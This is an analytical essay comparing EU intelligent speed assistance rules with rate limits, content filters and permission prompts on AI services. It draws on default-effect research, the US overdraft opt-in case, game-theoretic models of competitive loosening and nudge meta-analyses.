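# Default limits on AI capabilities: evidence from speed limiters, rate limits and tiered access

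## What a built-in limiter is, in cars and in AI services

A limiter is a built-in restriction that stops a product from doing everything its hardware or software could do. A lorry may stop accelerating at a set speed although its engine has power to spare, and a chatbot may decline a request although the model behind it could answer. Some limiters are hard caps, which the user has no permitted way to lift. Many others are defaults, which apply when the user does nothing, but the user can switch them off, override them briefly or apply for an exemption. This raises the question of whether default limits stay in place when the people they restrain can remove them.

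Companies that sell access to AI models have put many such limits on their services, most of them only a few years old. Limits in cars have a longer history, and the European Union has a detailed law on them. Every new car sold there since July 2024 has come with a system that reacts when the driver breaks the speed limit, and which the driver may turn off. We begin with this rule because lawmakers had to decide exactly how easy turning the system off should be.

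### How the EU speed assistance rule works

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a car system that detects the speed limit and, when the driver exceeds it, gives a warning, pushes back on the pedal or reduces power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) makes ISA compulsory and sets five minimum requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) adds the technical details on timings, tolerances and test drives.

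The EU introduced its requirement for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in two steps. Before a manufacturer can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority has to certify the design, a procedure called type-approval. From 6 July 2022, authorities had to refuse type-approval to any new design without ISA. From 7 July 2024, they also had to refuse registration to any new vehicle without it, including those built to older designs. The rule covers cars, vans, buses and lorries. It does not apply to vehicles that were already registered, so drivers can avoid ISA by keeping an older car.

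A compliant system has to find the limit and then respond when the driver exceeds it. To find the limit it may use a camera, a digital map or both, and a number on a real roadside sign takes precedence over stored data. Examiners check the result on a public-road drive of 400 km through towns, country roads and motorways. Their measure is

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

where d_total is the distance driven under limits that the system ought to know, and d_correct is the part of that distance on which it had the limit right. A pass takes 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. On a full 400 km drive, then, a car may have the wrong limit for 40 km and still pass. Signs go missing, vandals damage them and bad weather hides them. The Commission gives these difficulties as its reason for leaving responsibility with the driver and treating ISA as "a best-effort driver assistance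 system".

For the response, each manufacturer picks one of four forms of feedback:

- **Light and sound.** A light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the car passing the limit. If the driver carries on, a sound follows, and it comes sooner the faster the car is going: after six seconds just above the limit, after three seconds at 130% of it. The sound may never last more than five seconds.
- **Light and pedal signal.** The sequence is the same, but the accelerator vibrates or stiffens in place of the sound, for twelve seconds at most.
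- **Stiffer pedal alone.** The accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot within 1.5 seconds, for up to twenty seconds.
- **Speed control.** The car cuts its own engine power within 1.5 seconds and tries to settle at the limit or slightly below it.

If a driver holds 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, in a car with the light and the sound, the light starts flashing almost at once. The sound begins after five seconds and has stopped by the tenth, and the light can go out five seconds later. The rule then generally requires no more warnings until the car has slowed below the limit or reached a lower one. The Commission kept the signals this short "in order to minimise driver annoyance". This version of ISA hardly counts as a limiter, since it makes speeding slightly unpleasant for a few seconds but restricts nothing.

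When the car does intervene, the driver can override it, which means exceeding a limit for a moment without changing the setting. The European Union's regulation forbids ISA systems that prevent the driver from exceeding the indicated speed. With speed control, the driver must be able to override the system by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper, and the manufacturer may not require the driver to floor the pedal. The system then stops intervening until the car is back at the limit, the limit drops, or the driver takes the foot off the pedal for more than six seconds. Drivers who want more resistance may choose a stricter setting that does require flooring the pedal.

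The driver can also switch ISA off, either completely or only the part that warns or intervenes. Neither text sets a minimum number of steps for this, so a single button is enough, and switching the system back on must not take more steps than switching it off. The same regulation requires a sequence of actions to switch off automatic emergency braking or lane-keeping in cars and vans, and the driver can only switch off one system at a time. Nobody may deactivate the event data recorder, which stores speed and braking around the moment of a crash. The recorder does not limit the car, but its inclusion in the same law shows that legislators had firmer options and chose a softer one for speed.

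Drivers can switch ISA off, but it has to be running again each time the car is started, although a manufacturer may make this depend on the driver's door having been opened since the previous start. ISA is therefore an opt-out (the restriction applies unless the user removes it) with a resetting setting (the choice returns to the default at each new start). A retained setting stays as the user last left it. The European Commission's rules also include a retained setting, which lets a driver permanently silence the soft chime that announces a change of speed limit. Someone who dislikes ISA and drives to work and back five days a week has to switch it off about ten times a week. With a retained setting, they would only have to do so once in the life of the car.

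Lawmakers provided for checks on whether this design would work. Manufacturers have to report the share of driving done with ISA on and off (broken down by form of feedback), how often drivers override it, and how long they typically leave it on before switching it off. National authorities had to pass the totals to the Commission every six months for two years from July 2024. The Commission must also give the European Parliament and the member states a review by July 2027 that covers error rates and "convenience for the user". In July 2026 the Commission was already examining technology that would slow speeding cars automatically, according to The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026).

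### The belief that the rule forces cars to slow down

Many accounts of the rule overstate what the law requires. The Highways News headline *Cars will “slow down if drivers are speeding” under EU safety tech* mentions only the slowing, while the article's first sentence lists vibration and sound as alternatives. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, Rod Dennis, a spokesman for the British motoring organisation RAC, said that a driver who exceeds the limit hears a warning and that the car then slows down automatically. Some cars on the market do this, but the law does not require it. According to the European Commission's summary, *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, two of the four options only warn drivers, and drivers can override the other two.

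Jack Cousens of the AA, another British motoring organisation, made the opposite simplification when he called ISA "only an advisory system" in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*. That is true of a car that beeps but misleading about a car that cuts its own power. The law requires the system to react to speeding, lets the manufacturer decide whether it only warns the driver or also intervenes, and guarantees that the driver can always override it.

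*Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* (2021), a statement from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), attributes the weakest option, a mere sound, to "strong and sustained industry pressure". ETSC campaigns for tougher rules, so this is one party's account of the negotiation. It also made a technical objection, that sounds annoy drivers, who then switch them off. ETSC estimated that systems that cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%, and said that drivers who already had them liked them. If ETSC is right, the limit that restrains drivers least could also be the one they are most likely to switch off, because a limit can irritate people without restraining them much.

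ISA is also easy to confuse with older limiters that ignore road signs. Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) recounts that BMW capped its twelve-cylinder 750i at 250 km/h in 1987, and that Mercedes and Audi later adopted the same limit. Volvo capped its new cars at 180 km/h in 2020, and Renault announced a similar limit the next year. For the driver these are hard caps, but they restrict little, since 180 km/h is illegal on nearly every road in Europe. EU law also imposes a hard cap on buses and lorries by requiring them to carry a speed limitation device. Ford and Volvo have also sold a limiter that lets the owner set a top speed for anyone driving with a particular key.

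### The limits on AI services

Most people use AI models as a service. The model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The provider can place restrictions at several points along the way, and five kinds of restriction are common.

A rate limit caps how much a customer may use a service in a given time. A chatbot might accept a few dozen messages in an afternoon and then make the customer wait until evening. Paying subscribers usually get a higher limit, or a stronger model that free users cannot select. This is a form of tiered access, in which customers get different abilities or allowances depending on payment, an identity check or a stated purpose.

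Content filters block certain material. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes two layers of filtering for people who build apps on its Gemini models. Built-in protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, are always active, and customers cannot modify them. The second layer consists of adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. These filters use classifiers, which are separate models that label requests or answers and can block them. A classifier rates how likely a text is to belong to a harmful category and how serious the harm would be. These ratings can differ, since a friendly insult is very probably an insult but does little harm. The app's developer picks a threshold for each category, from blocking everything above a negligible rating to switching the filter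 off.

The app's developer therefore adjusts these filters. People who use the finished app are bound by the developer's choices, much as someone who borrows a Volvo is bound by the speed limit set on the owner's key. Whether a filter can be removed depends on who the user is, so the same filter can be a default for the business that builds on it and a hard cap for the public.

Permission prompts are used in AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A coding agent, for instance, waits for approval before it deletes a folder. Finally, a provider may restrict an ability to verified users. A model that is good at finding security holes could help attackers as much as defenders, so the provider might offer that ability only to security professionals who have proved their identity and place of work.

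These limits, on the road and online, differ in who sets them, who can change them, what a change requires, and whether it lasts.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can change it | What the change costs | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA, pushing past it | EU law; the carmaker picks the feedback | The driver | A firmer press on the pedal, or nothing where ISA only warns | No, it ends when the car is back at the limit |
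| ISA, switching it off | EU law | The driver | A button press or a few menu steps | No, ISA returns at the next start |
| Emergency braking, lane-keeping | EU law | The driver | A sequence of actions for each system | No, both return at the next start |
| Speed limitation device in buses and lorries | EU law | Not the driver | No permitted way | – |
| Fixed top speed of a car model | The carmaker | Only the carmaker | No permitted way for the driver | – |
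| Speed limit on a key | The car's owner | The owner, not the borrower | A change of setting | Yes |
| Rate limit | The AI provider | The provider; customers can wait or pay | Time or money | Only until the customer reaches the next ceiling |
| Paid plan | The AI provider | The customer | A subscription | As long as the customer pays |
| Adjustable content filter | The provider offers the range, the app's developer chooses | The app's developer, not the app's user | A line of code | Yes, while the code stays as it is |
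| Built-in content protections | The AI provider | Only the provider | No permitted way for customers | – |
| Permission prompt | The AI provider | The user | A click each time | Usually for one action |
| Ability for verified users | The AI provider | The provider, when a user applies | Proof of identity or purpose, and a wait | Until the provider withdraws it |

The permission prompt is the closest AI counterpart to ISA in this table. In both cases, the person can always go ahead with little effort, and the restriction returns the next time. Some agents let the user approve a whole class of actions in advance, so that the choice persists instead of resetting. The content filter, though known as a "safety setting", is less like ISA because it stays off once a developer turns it off.

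### Safety limits and rationing limits

Some of these limits exist to prevent harm. Others exist because computing power costs money or because the provider wants to sell upgrades. They can look the same to customers, because the service refuses in each case. A fairly good way to tell them apart is to check whether the provider will lift the limit for anyone who pays more. If it will, the limit is there to ration use. Google, by contrast, does not let customers pay to remove its protections against weapons content.

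Limits don't always fit into one category. A rate limit that saves computing power also slows down someone who wants to generate ten thousand fraudulent emails. A provider that restricts a new model to verified users may be worried about misuse, short of capacity, or both, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each reason matters.

Evidence about rationing limits may not carry over to safety limits, because providers have different incentives to keep them. A rationing limit saves or earns the provider money, so the provider has a strong reason to keep it even when customers complain. A safety limit reduces the provider's sales, and much of its benefit goes to people who are not customers. A rate limit that has lasted for years is therefore weak evidence that a safety filter will last. Similarly, when customers leave a service because they ran out of messages, that does not show they would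 leave over a safety filter.

### Three pressures, and the limits of the car comparison

One of three pressures that could weaken a removable limit comes from users, who may switch it off or press past it out of habit. Forecasts about ISA conflict on whether drivers will do this. Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a motoring research body, told reporters that many drivers "will tire of switching it off" after each daily reset and learn to live with it. ETSC expected annoyed drivers to switch it off, at least where the car only makes a noise.

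Limits also differ in how easily buyers can switch to a less restricted product, which is called substitution. The EU rule requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) from every manufacturer, so a buyer cannot avoid it by choosing a different brand of new car, although brands can still compete to make their version the easiest to ignore. Great Britain does not require ISA, but Dennis of the RAC expected manufacturers to include it there anyway because leaving it out would raise production costs. Volvo, by contrast, introduced its 180 km/h cap without a mandate and, as Rzeczpospolita notes, conceded that it might lose customers. Most AI limits resemble Volvo's cap because a single company sets them and its rivals can choose differently.

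The remaining pressure is the autonomy argument, the moral claim that a limit wrongs users by taking a decision that is theirs. Gooding voiced this worry in Highways News: "Increasingly, the car is going to decide what you can and can't do." In discussions of AI, "agent autonomy" means something else, which is how much a system does without asking a person. A permission prompt reduces the agent's autonomy but leaves more decisions with the user, who might resent the interruption but could hardly object that it takes a choice away.

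Against all three pressures, ISA is backed by public law in a way that most AI limits are not. It adds no prohibition of its own. A driver who switches it off is still subject to the same speed limit, set and posted by a public authority, and to the same police and fines. When an AI provider's filter is removed, often no public rule restricts what it blocked. Google does hold developers who loosen its filters to its policy on prohibited uses, but that policy is a private company's contract. The comparison holds better for the small set of material, such as child abuse imagery, that the law forbids whatever the provider decides.

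Speeding also happens in public, where cameras, police and pedestrians can see it. The European Commission's rules bar ISA from keeping records of speeding beyond what the system needs to function, so enforcement depends on people outside the car. An AI service's provider can inspect every request, but almost nobody else can, and if a user runs a downloaded model at home, nobody else can see the requests at all. Limits on AI are also harder to apply, because detecting speeding only requires comparing two numbers, whereas a classifier has to judge what a text means and how much damage it might do. Disputes about wrongly blocked requests are therefore likely to be harder to settle than disputes about misread road signs, for which carmakers get a 10% allowance.

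Finally, drivers and AI customers differ in how easily they can escape a limit. A driver can switch off ISA, but an AI provider's filter runs on a server that customers can't control, which makes a real hard cap much easier to build. However, replacing a car costs thousands of euros, while opening an account with a rival chatbot takes minutes. AI limits are therefore probably threatened more by customers moving to a rival than by customers turning the limits off.

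## Theory: when a default holds and when it gives way

Whether a removable limit lasts depends partly on whether users think removing it is worth the trouble, and companies often decide how much trouble that will be. Most of the theory comes from pensions, banking and consumer software. Applying it elsewhere requires some care, because a pension default mainly protects the person who accepts it, while a speed limiter or a filter against cyberattacks also protects strangers.

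### Why people leave defaults alone

People choose an option more often when it is the default. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011) give three explanations in *Partitioning Default Effects*: effort, implied advice and the reference point.

Effort includes the physical work of changing a setting and the mental work of deciding what one wants. People respond to the effort they expect, which can be very different from the effort required. In *When Nudges Fail*, the law professor Lauren Willis (2013) gives the example of a computer novice who assumes that installing a new browser will be slow and difficult, though it is almost automatic. Others don't know that they have a choice. In one study that Willis cites, 19% of the employees who had stayed with a retirement plan's default said they hadn't known they could leave it.

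People may also read a default as advice. An employee whose company enrols everyone in a pension may assume that someone competent thought enrolment was wise. Automatic enrolment affects people's choices more than a default of non-enrolment does, and Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, attributes the difference to the information each default conveys. Reading a default as advice depends on trust, however, and Willis notes that consumers often opt out when they think whoever set the default has interests opposed to theirs.

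People count gains and losses from a reference point. Someone who already has the default option sees giving it up as a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. Dinner and colleagues tested one account of how this happens. Participants imagined that a contractor had renovated their home, fitted either cheap, inefficient bulbs or expensive, efficient ones, and offered to swap them at no extra cost. Before choosing, they wrote down every thought they had about the decision and marked which bulb it favoured. They tended to list thoughts favouring the fitted bulb earlier and to list more of them, and this difference statistically accounted for the default effect. Participants also rated how much ease and the contractor's apparent wishes had swayed them, but these ratings did not predict who kept the default.

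Effort may still explain default effects elsewhere, since switching took little effort here: a contractor would swap the bulbs for free. People who already leaned towards a bulb might also have listed its merits first. However, in a later experiment the researchers weakened the default effect by changing the order in which participants considered the options, which makes it more plausible that the order of thoughts affects the choice.

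Without influences like these, a default may do very little. Willis describes an experiment in which the default had little or no effect on what participants chose. Leaving it was easy, free and obvious, and the participants had spent no time in the default position, could not postpone the decision and had no reason to take the default as advice.

Only some of these influences help keep intelligent speed assistance (ISA) switched on. Switching it off takes a little effort, and some drivers may take the default as sound advice from the authorities. But a driver used to an older car probably treats a silent dashboard as normal, so the warning feels like a loss and switching it off feels like getting the quiet back. For the same reason, an AI provider may find it easier to keep a filter a chatbot has had since launch than one added a year later.

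### A model of the decision to switch

A small model shows how much depends on whether a setting resets. Suppose that a user gains b each time they use a product without its limit, and that removing the limit costs them c in time and bother. They expect to use the product N times. A user who compares the gain with the cost will remove the limit under these conditions:

With a retained setting: b × N > c

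With a resetting setting: b > c

The numbers in this example are invented. Let the benefit of one trip without the limit (b) be 0.01, the effort of removing the limit (c) be 1, and the number of trips (N) be 500, which is about a year of driving to work and back. If the setting is retained, the user spends 1 unit of effort once and gains 5 over the year, so they remove the limit. If it resets, they would have to spend 1 unit before every trip to gain 0.01, so they leave the limit on. To keep this user from removing the limit, a designer would have to raise the effort above 5 with a retained setting, but only above 0.01 with one that resets.

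A resetting default holds only while switching it off each time takes more effort than it is worth, and people look for ways to make repeated chores easier. If a shortcut cuts that effort, c, from 1 to 0.1, nothing changes, because 0.1 is still ten times the gain. If it cuts c to 0.005, the user removes the limit on every trip and ends the year 2.5 better off. A resetting default can therefore look sturdy through a series of small conveniences and then fail all at once. Across a population the change is more gradual, because some users gain more than others from removing the limit. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, a quarter of them switch when c is 0.015 and three quarters when c is 0.005.

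Practice can have the same effect as a shortcut. Perhaps the first attempt takes 1 unit of effort, because the driver has to search the menus, and each later one takes 0.005. The first trip then leaves the driver 0.99 worse off, but the other 499 bring a total gain of almost 2.5, so learning the sequence is worthwhile. A driver who thinks only about today's trip never starts. A salesman who teaches the sequence on the day of purchase spares the driver the initial search.

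The advice and reference-point explanations also fit into the model. A user who takes the default as good advice may put a lower value on b. For the reference point, suppose that removing the limit also gives up protection that the user values at s per use, and that they multiply this loss by a factor λ because they are used to having it. With a retained setting they switch only if

(b − λs) × N > c

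With s at 0.0045 and no extra weight on losses (λ = 1), the left side is 2.75 and the user switches. If losses count double (λ = 2), the left side falls to 0.5 and the user stays with the default. Extra weight on losses can therefore keep a default in place, but only among people who value the protection. For a driver who sees no benefit in ISA, s is zero, so λ has no effect.

Designers influence b as well as c. The annoying sounds that the European Transport Safety Council objected to raise b, so a louder warning could deter speeding in cars where it stays on but also lead more drivers to switch it off.

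### Who leaves matters more than how many

A default that most users keep can still leave most of the harm in place. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 20% of users who opt out cause 60% of the harm. The default then covers only the remaining 40%, and if it halves that harm, it prevents 20% of the total. These figures imply that the average person who opts out causes six times as much harm as the average person who stays, which is plausible where a small group causes most of the harm.

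The switching model gives a reason to expect this pattern. People with the largest b leave the default first, and for many limits these are the people the limit is meant to restrain. A driver who speeds on every trip hears the warning constantly, and so has more reason to look for the button that turns it off than a driver who rarely speeds.

Because of selection, a default can also cover a larger share of the harm than of the users. If 20% of users remove a content filter, and they are mostly novelists and doctors with a legitimate need for the material, they might cause only 5% of the harm, and the default would still cover the other 95%. Estimating a limit's benefit therefore requires knowing who removes it as well as how many users keep it.

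### When a company profits from people leaving

The arithmetic so far treats c as fixed, but Willis examined a case in which companies had a reason to lower it and the means to do so. An overdraft occurs when a customer withdraws more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference. In 2006, the median fee American banks charged for this was $27, while the median debit-card overdraft was about $20. For a one-week loan, that is an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. From 2010, a federal rule barred banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service, so the default became to decline the payment at no charge.

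The regulators expected inertia to protect customers, citing the success of automatic pension enrolment. To prevent evasion, they also required that customers actively opt in, that banks describe the service in a separate notice, and that banks give customers who declined the same account terms as those who accepted.

Banks that wanted the revenue still got many customers to sign up. Willis warns that the figures vary widely by source, but an official study of large banks found that 15% of all accounts had accepted coverage by the end of 2010. Among customers with more than ten overdrafts in the first half of that year, the share was 45%. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. Total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, according to one estimate.

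The difference between 15% and 45% is an example of the selection problem in real data. Before the rule, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of the fees. Regulators designed the default particularly for frequent users like these, and banks concentrated their marketing on them.

The banks' methods closely match the explanations of default effects. They reduced effort by sending stamped cards with a single box to tick and letting customers accept by pressing a button on a cash machine. New customers had to tick either yes or no, so keeping the default took as much work as leaving it. Some banks blocked online banking until the customer answered. Several supplied advice by telling customers that most members preferred to have the service. To move the reference point, banks began their campaigns before the rule took effect, when customers still had coverage,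 and urged them not to "lose" it.

The banks also made staying with the default unpleasant. Customers who declined kept receiving calls, letters and pop-up screens, and in one survey almost half of those who had accepted said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In the model's terms, the banks both lowered c and raised b.

Confusion also led people to give up the default. Nearly two thirds of those who had accepted coverage said that one reason was to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule did not affect. Confusion usually favours a default because people avoid choices they don't understand, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, explain how it can also weaken one. Mechanical obstacles such as forms and queues make people more likely to keep a default, but when it is hard to find out what the options mean, the result can be "uninformed opt-out", in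 which people leave a default without understanding what they give up.

Willis rejects the alternative explanation that customers simply wanted overdrafts, citing a 2012 poll in which over 75% of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. That is fairly persuasive, although people who have just paid a fee may say this and still want the payment to go through when they are at the till. Willis also concedes that the evidence cannot settle whether those who accepted overdrafts were better or worse off. Much of the material on sales tactics comes from consumer-complaint websites and advocacy groups, so it is stronger evidence of what some banks did than of how much each tactic mattered.

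Willis concludes from this case and others that a default is likely to fail when a motivated company opposes it and can reach people when they are choosing, especially if they find the choice confusing or have no firm preference. Profit seems to matter most. American law set a similar default for fees on spending beyond a credit-card limit, but it also capped the fees. Most card issuers decided the remaining revenue was not worth a campaign against the default, and some dropped the fees altogether.

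A company can draw people away from a default even if it doesn't control how they opt out. When Sweden introduced individual pension accounts, the government ran the system and provided a cheap default fund. Private fund managers had no role in running it, but they advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away from the default. A default can also fail even if every user keeps it, when it depends on other companies to honor it. Microsoft announced that its new browser would by default send websites a request not to track the user, and companies that track people online promptly said they would ignore it.

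By this standard, ISA faces weaker opposition than the overdraft rule did. A carmaker designs the button and the sound, so it has as much access to drivers as a bank had to its customers, but it earns nothing extra when a driver switches the system off. It wants a car that doesn't irritate people. An AI provider's interest depends on the limit. For example, permission prompts slow down an agent that customers may be paying for by the task, so the provider has a reason to offer an "approve everything" setting, and many users would struggle to say what that setting allows.

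### Making removal deliberately costly

If a default is too easy to remove, lawmakers could make removing it harder. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ian Ayres (2012) studies what he calls altering rules, the conditions people must meet to replace a default. Usually these conditions should be as easy to meet as possible. But Ayres argues, with a numerical example, that a deliberate obstacle can sometimes work better than either free choice or a ban.

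One hundred pairs of people are each deciding whether to drop a default term from a contract. Eighty of the pairs would gain $5 by doing so and twenty would gain $100. Each time a pair drops the term, outsiders lose $25. If dropping it costs nothing, every pair does so, and society is $100 worse off because the pairs gain $2,400 and outsiders lose $2,500. If dropping it costs $100.01, no pair does, and the total is zero. If it costs $5.01, only the twenty pairs that would gain $100 drop the term. They gain $2,000, outsiders lose $500, and about $100 is wasted on the cost of dropping it, which leaves society almost $1,400 better off. A tax of $25 would sort the pairs equally well without the waste, as Ayres acknowledges, but not every lawmaker can impose one.

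The result assumes that everyone who drops the term does the same damage, which is often untrue of limiters. Suppose instead that each of the twenty keen pairs costs outsiders $120. The $5.01 obstacle then lets through the very pairs it should stop, and society ends up about $500 worse off than under a ban. Ayres similarly notes that people who overestimate what they will gain are the least likely to let a cost deter them. An obstacle that tests only how badly someone wants to remove a limit will not keep out a determined fraudster or a habitual speeder.

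Other obstacles test something besides how much a person wants to leave the default. Ayres discusses rules that require people to take a class or pass a test before they may leave a default, and rules that set different conditions for different groups. An AI provider that asks for proof of a security job before it unlocks an ability uses this kind of obstacle. Such tests easily become a formality. Students who take out certain American federal loans must show they understand the terms, and Ayres found that they could pass the standard online test by answering "true" or "all of the above" to every question.

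Obstacles also become less effective with repetition. Ayres gives the example of a computer that asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. Some users learn to click "delete" and press the enter key in one movement, without thinking about the question. He considers an extra confirmation worthwhile when the harm from the mistakes it prevents exceeds the added effort plus the harm of discouraging people from changes they really wanted. With invented numbers, a thousand prompts that each take effort valued at 0.01 are worthwhile if they prevent one mistake whose harm is valued at 50, assuming they deter nothing useful. If the user approves all thousand without reading them, they take effort valued at 10 and prevent nothing.

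In design guidelines that Ayres quotes, Microsoft advises programmers to "make confirmations require thought", for instance by adding the word "anyway" to the button to suggest there is a reason to stop. A better prompt delays the habit of confirming without thinking, but someone who sees it forty times a day will probably still develop it.

Willis is more sceptical of making defaults burdensome to remove in general. The burden also falls on people who opt out to their own detriment, whom the default was meant to help. It may deter the wrong group, since an hour on hold puts off busy people more than reckless ones. Companies can also work around it. Willis considers a default that returns before every transaction, much as ISA does each time the vehicle starts, and predicts that banks would respond with a box that customers tick every time without thinking. To stop such workarounds, regulators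 would have to control the buttons, the wording and the marketing, which would turn the default into something close to an ordinary mandate.

The EU rule fixes how often a driver must switch ISA off, but it leaves the cost of each action to the carmaker.

### Why two companies may both loosen a limit

Carmakers and AI providers decide how hard their default limits are to override while competing for customers. Ayres observes that buyers may avoid software with paternalistic barriers. If so, any company that sets a strict limit risks losing customers to its rivals.

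Imagine two companies, A and B, that each earn 6 a year while both keep a strict limit. A company that loosens its limit alone takes customers worth 4 from the other, but also bears an expected cost of 2 from accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity. If both loosen, no customers move and each bears the cost. The payoffs are invented:

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
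| **A loosens** | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B stays strict, A earns 8 by loosening and 6 by staying strict. If B loosens, A earns 4 by loosening and 2 by staying strict. Loosening is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both loosen and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because the customers a company can win by loosening (worth 4) outweigh the cost it bears (2).

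Whether the companies regret loosening their limits depends on who bears the damage. If nearly all of it falls on outsiders, each company might suffer almost none. Both would still loosen their limits, but neither would regret it or have much reason to ask for a rule preventing it.

A rule that binds both companies can change the outcome. Suppose that any company that loosens its limit pays a penalty of 3. Loosening alone now earns 5 instead of 8, which is less than the 6 from staying strict. Loosening when the rival has loosened earns 1 instead of 4, which is less than the 2 from staying strict. Both companies therefore stay strict and earn 6, and neither pays the penalty. Enforcement has to be credible. If a regulator catches one violation in four, the penalty must be above 8 to outweigh the gain of 2 from loosening. The rule must also cover every serious competitor, because strict companies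 will still lose business if customers can switch to a foreign provider or a downloaded model that it doesn't cover.

Companies can sometimes restrain each other without a rule. If company B responds to any loosening by company A by loosening its own limit the next year, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. A company that looks more than two years ahead would therefore rather stay strict. This restraint requires each company to see what the other's limit really does, and it gets harder to maintain as more competitors enter.

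Even an effective rule only stops competition over what it specifies. Carmakers, for example, can still choose between stronger and milder forms of ISA. Suppose the milder version attracts customers worth 1 and adds 0.5 in expected costs. The companies then face the same dilemma as before, but with smaller stakes, and both end up with the mildest version the law allows. After that, they can compete on how easy ISA is to switch off. A button on the steering wheel may be enough to push c below b, and installing one breaks no rule.

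### When a strict limit attracts customers

The game assumes that customers prefer looser limits, but some don't. Willis points out that manufacturers often make the safest settings the default, which protects buyers from injury and manufacturers from lawsuits and reputational damage. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child may want a strict filter, and so may a bank choosing one for its staff.

Suppose that when only one company loosens, safety-minded customers worth 3 move to the strict company because they trust it more. The company that loosens alone now earns 5 instead of 8, and the strict one earns 5 instead of 2. Staying strict is now the better choice whatever the rival does, because it earns 6 rather than 5 if the rival stays strict, and 5 rather than 4 if the rival loosens. With these payoffs, safety-minded customers worth more than 2 are enough to reverse the original result without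 a regulator.

How much a company's reputation gains from a default limit depends on what customers can see. They notice the inconvenience every day, but they don't see the accidents the limit prevents. Reputation works best as an incentive when the harm falls on customers rather than strangers and people can trace it to a particular product. When the public blames the whole industry for one company's failure, a careful company shares the blame for its rival's carelessness and gets little credit for its own restraint.

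Customers may also sort themselves, with cautious ones choosing the strict company and the rest the loose one, and both companies could prosper. But if the 20% of users who cause 60% of the harm all choose the loose product, the strict company's good safety record would partly reflect who its customers are, and total harm might hardly fall.

A company that wants both kinds of customer can also ship a strict default that is very easy to turn off. Cautious buyers and journalists see the safe setting, and impatient users turn it off in a second. The company can truthfully say that the limit is on by default even if most of the people it was meant to restrain have switched it off.

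## Controlled experiments with limits that people can override

Researchers can test whether people switch off a limit that takes a second to remove by imposing the limit, letting people override it and recording what they do. Psychologists have run many experiments on defaults, but few tested restrictions that the participants disliked. Experiments with speed limiters and permission prompts are more relevant, but there are far fewer of them.

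### How far defaults shift choices

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, did this for 58 sets of results covering about 74,000 people. Each set compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The researchers expressed the effect as Cohen's d:

d = (average with opt-out − average with opt-in) / standard deviation

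The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average d for defaults was 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in experiments with a yes-or-no choice. If 40% of people would tick a box to get something, roughly 67% would keep it if the box was already ticked.

Individual results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were clearly negative, with fewer people ending up with the option when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. They also worked better where trained coders judged that participants would see the default as advice or as the status quo. The effort of opting out made no measurable difference, but the experiments hardly varied it, so they can't show how much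 a daily reset or a long application form would matter.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 publications on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Nudges include defaults, reminders and clearer labels. The average effect was 0.43 in the corrected version of the paper. For defaults alone, the version first published gave 0.62, close to the estimate by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

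Both averages depend on which experiments are published. Journals prefer positive results, and a small study usually needs a large effect to produce a clear result, so published studies can make an effect look bigger than it is. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data from Mertens and colleagues with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results are missing. The average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change how options are arranged, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence for this group undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the group's estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. They did not publish a separate figure for defaults.

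Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own, narrower set of studies for the same problem and got the opposite result. Their test suggested that the missing studies had unusually large effects, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. They thought researchers might not bother to publish another confirmation of a well-known effect. They also advised caution, because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

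Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the reading that nudges do nothing. That reading relies on a correction for unpublished results, which assumes that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the results in the data are positive, researchers would have to have left a great many negative ones unpublished. They may have done so, but it is also possible that nudges seldom backfire and that most have tiny effects while a few have large ones. Both explanations would produce much the same published record, so the data cannot distinguish between them.

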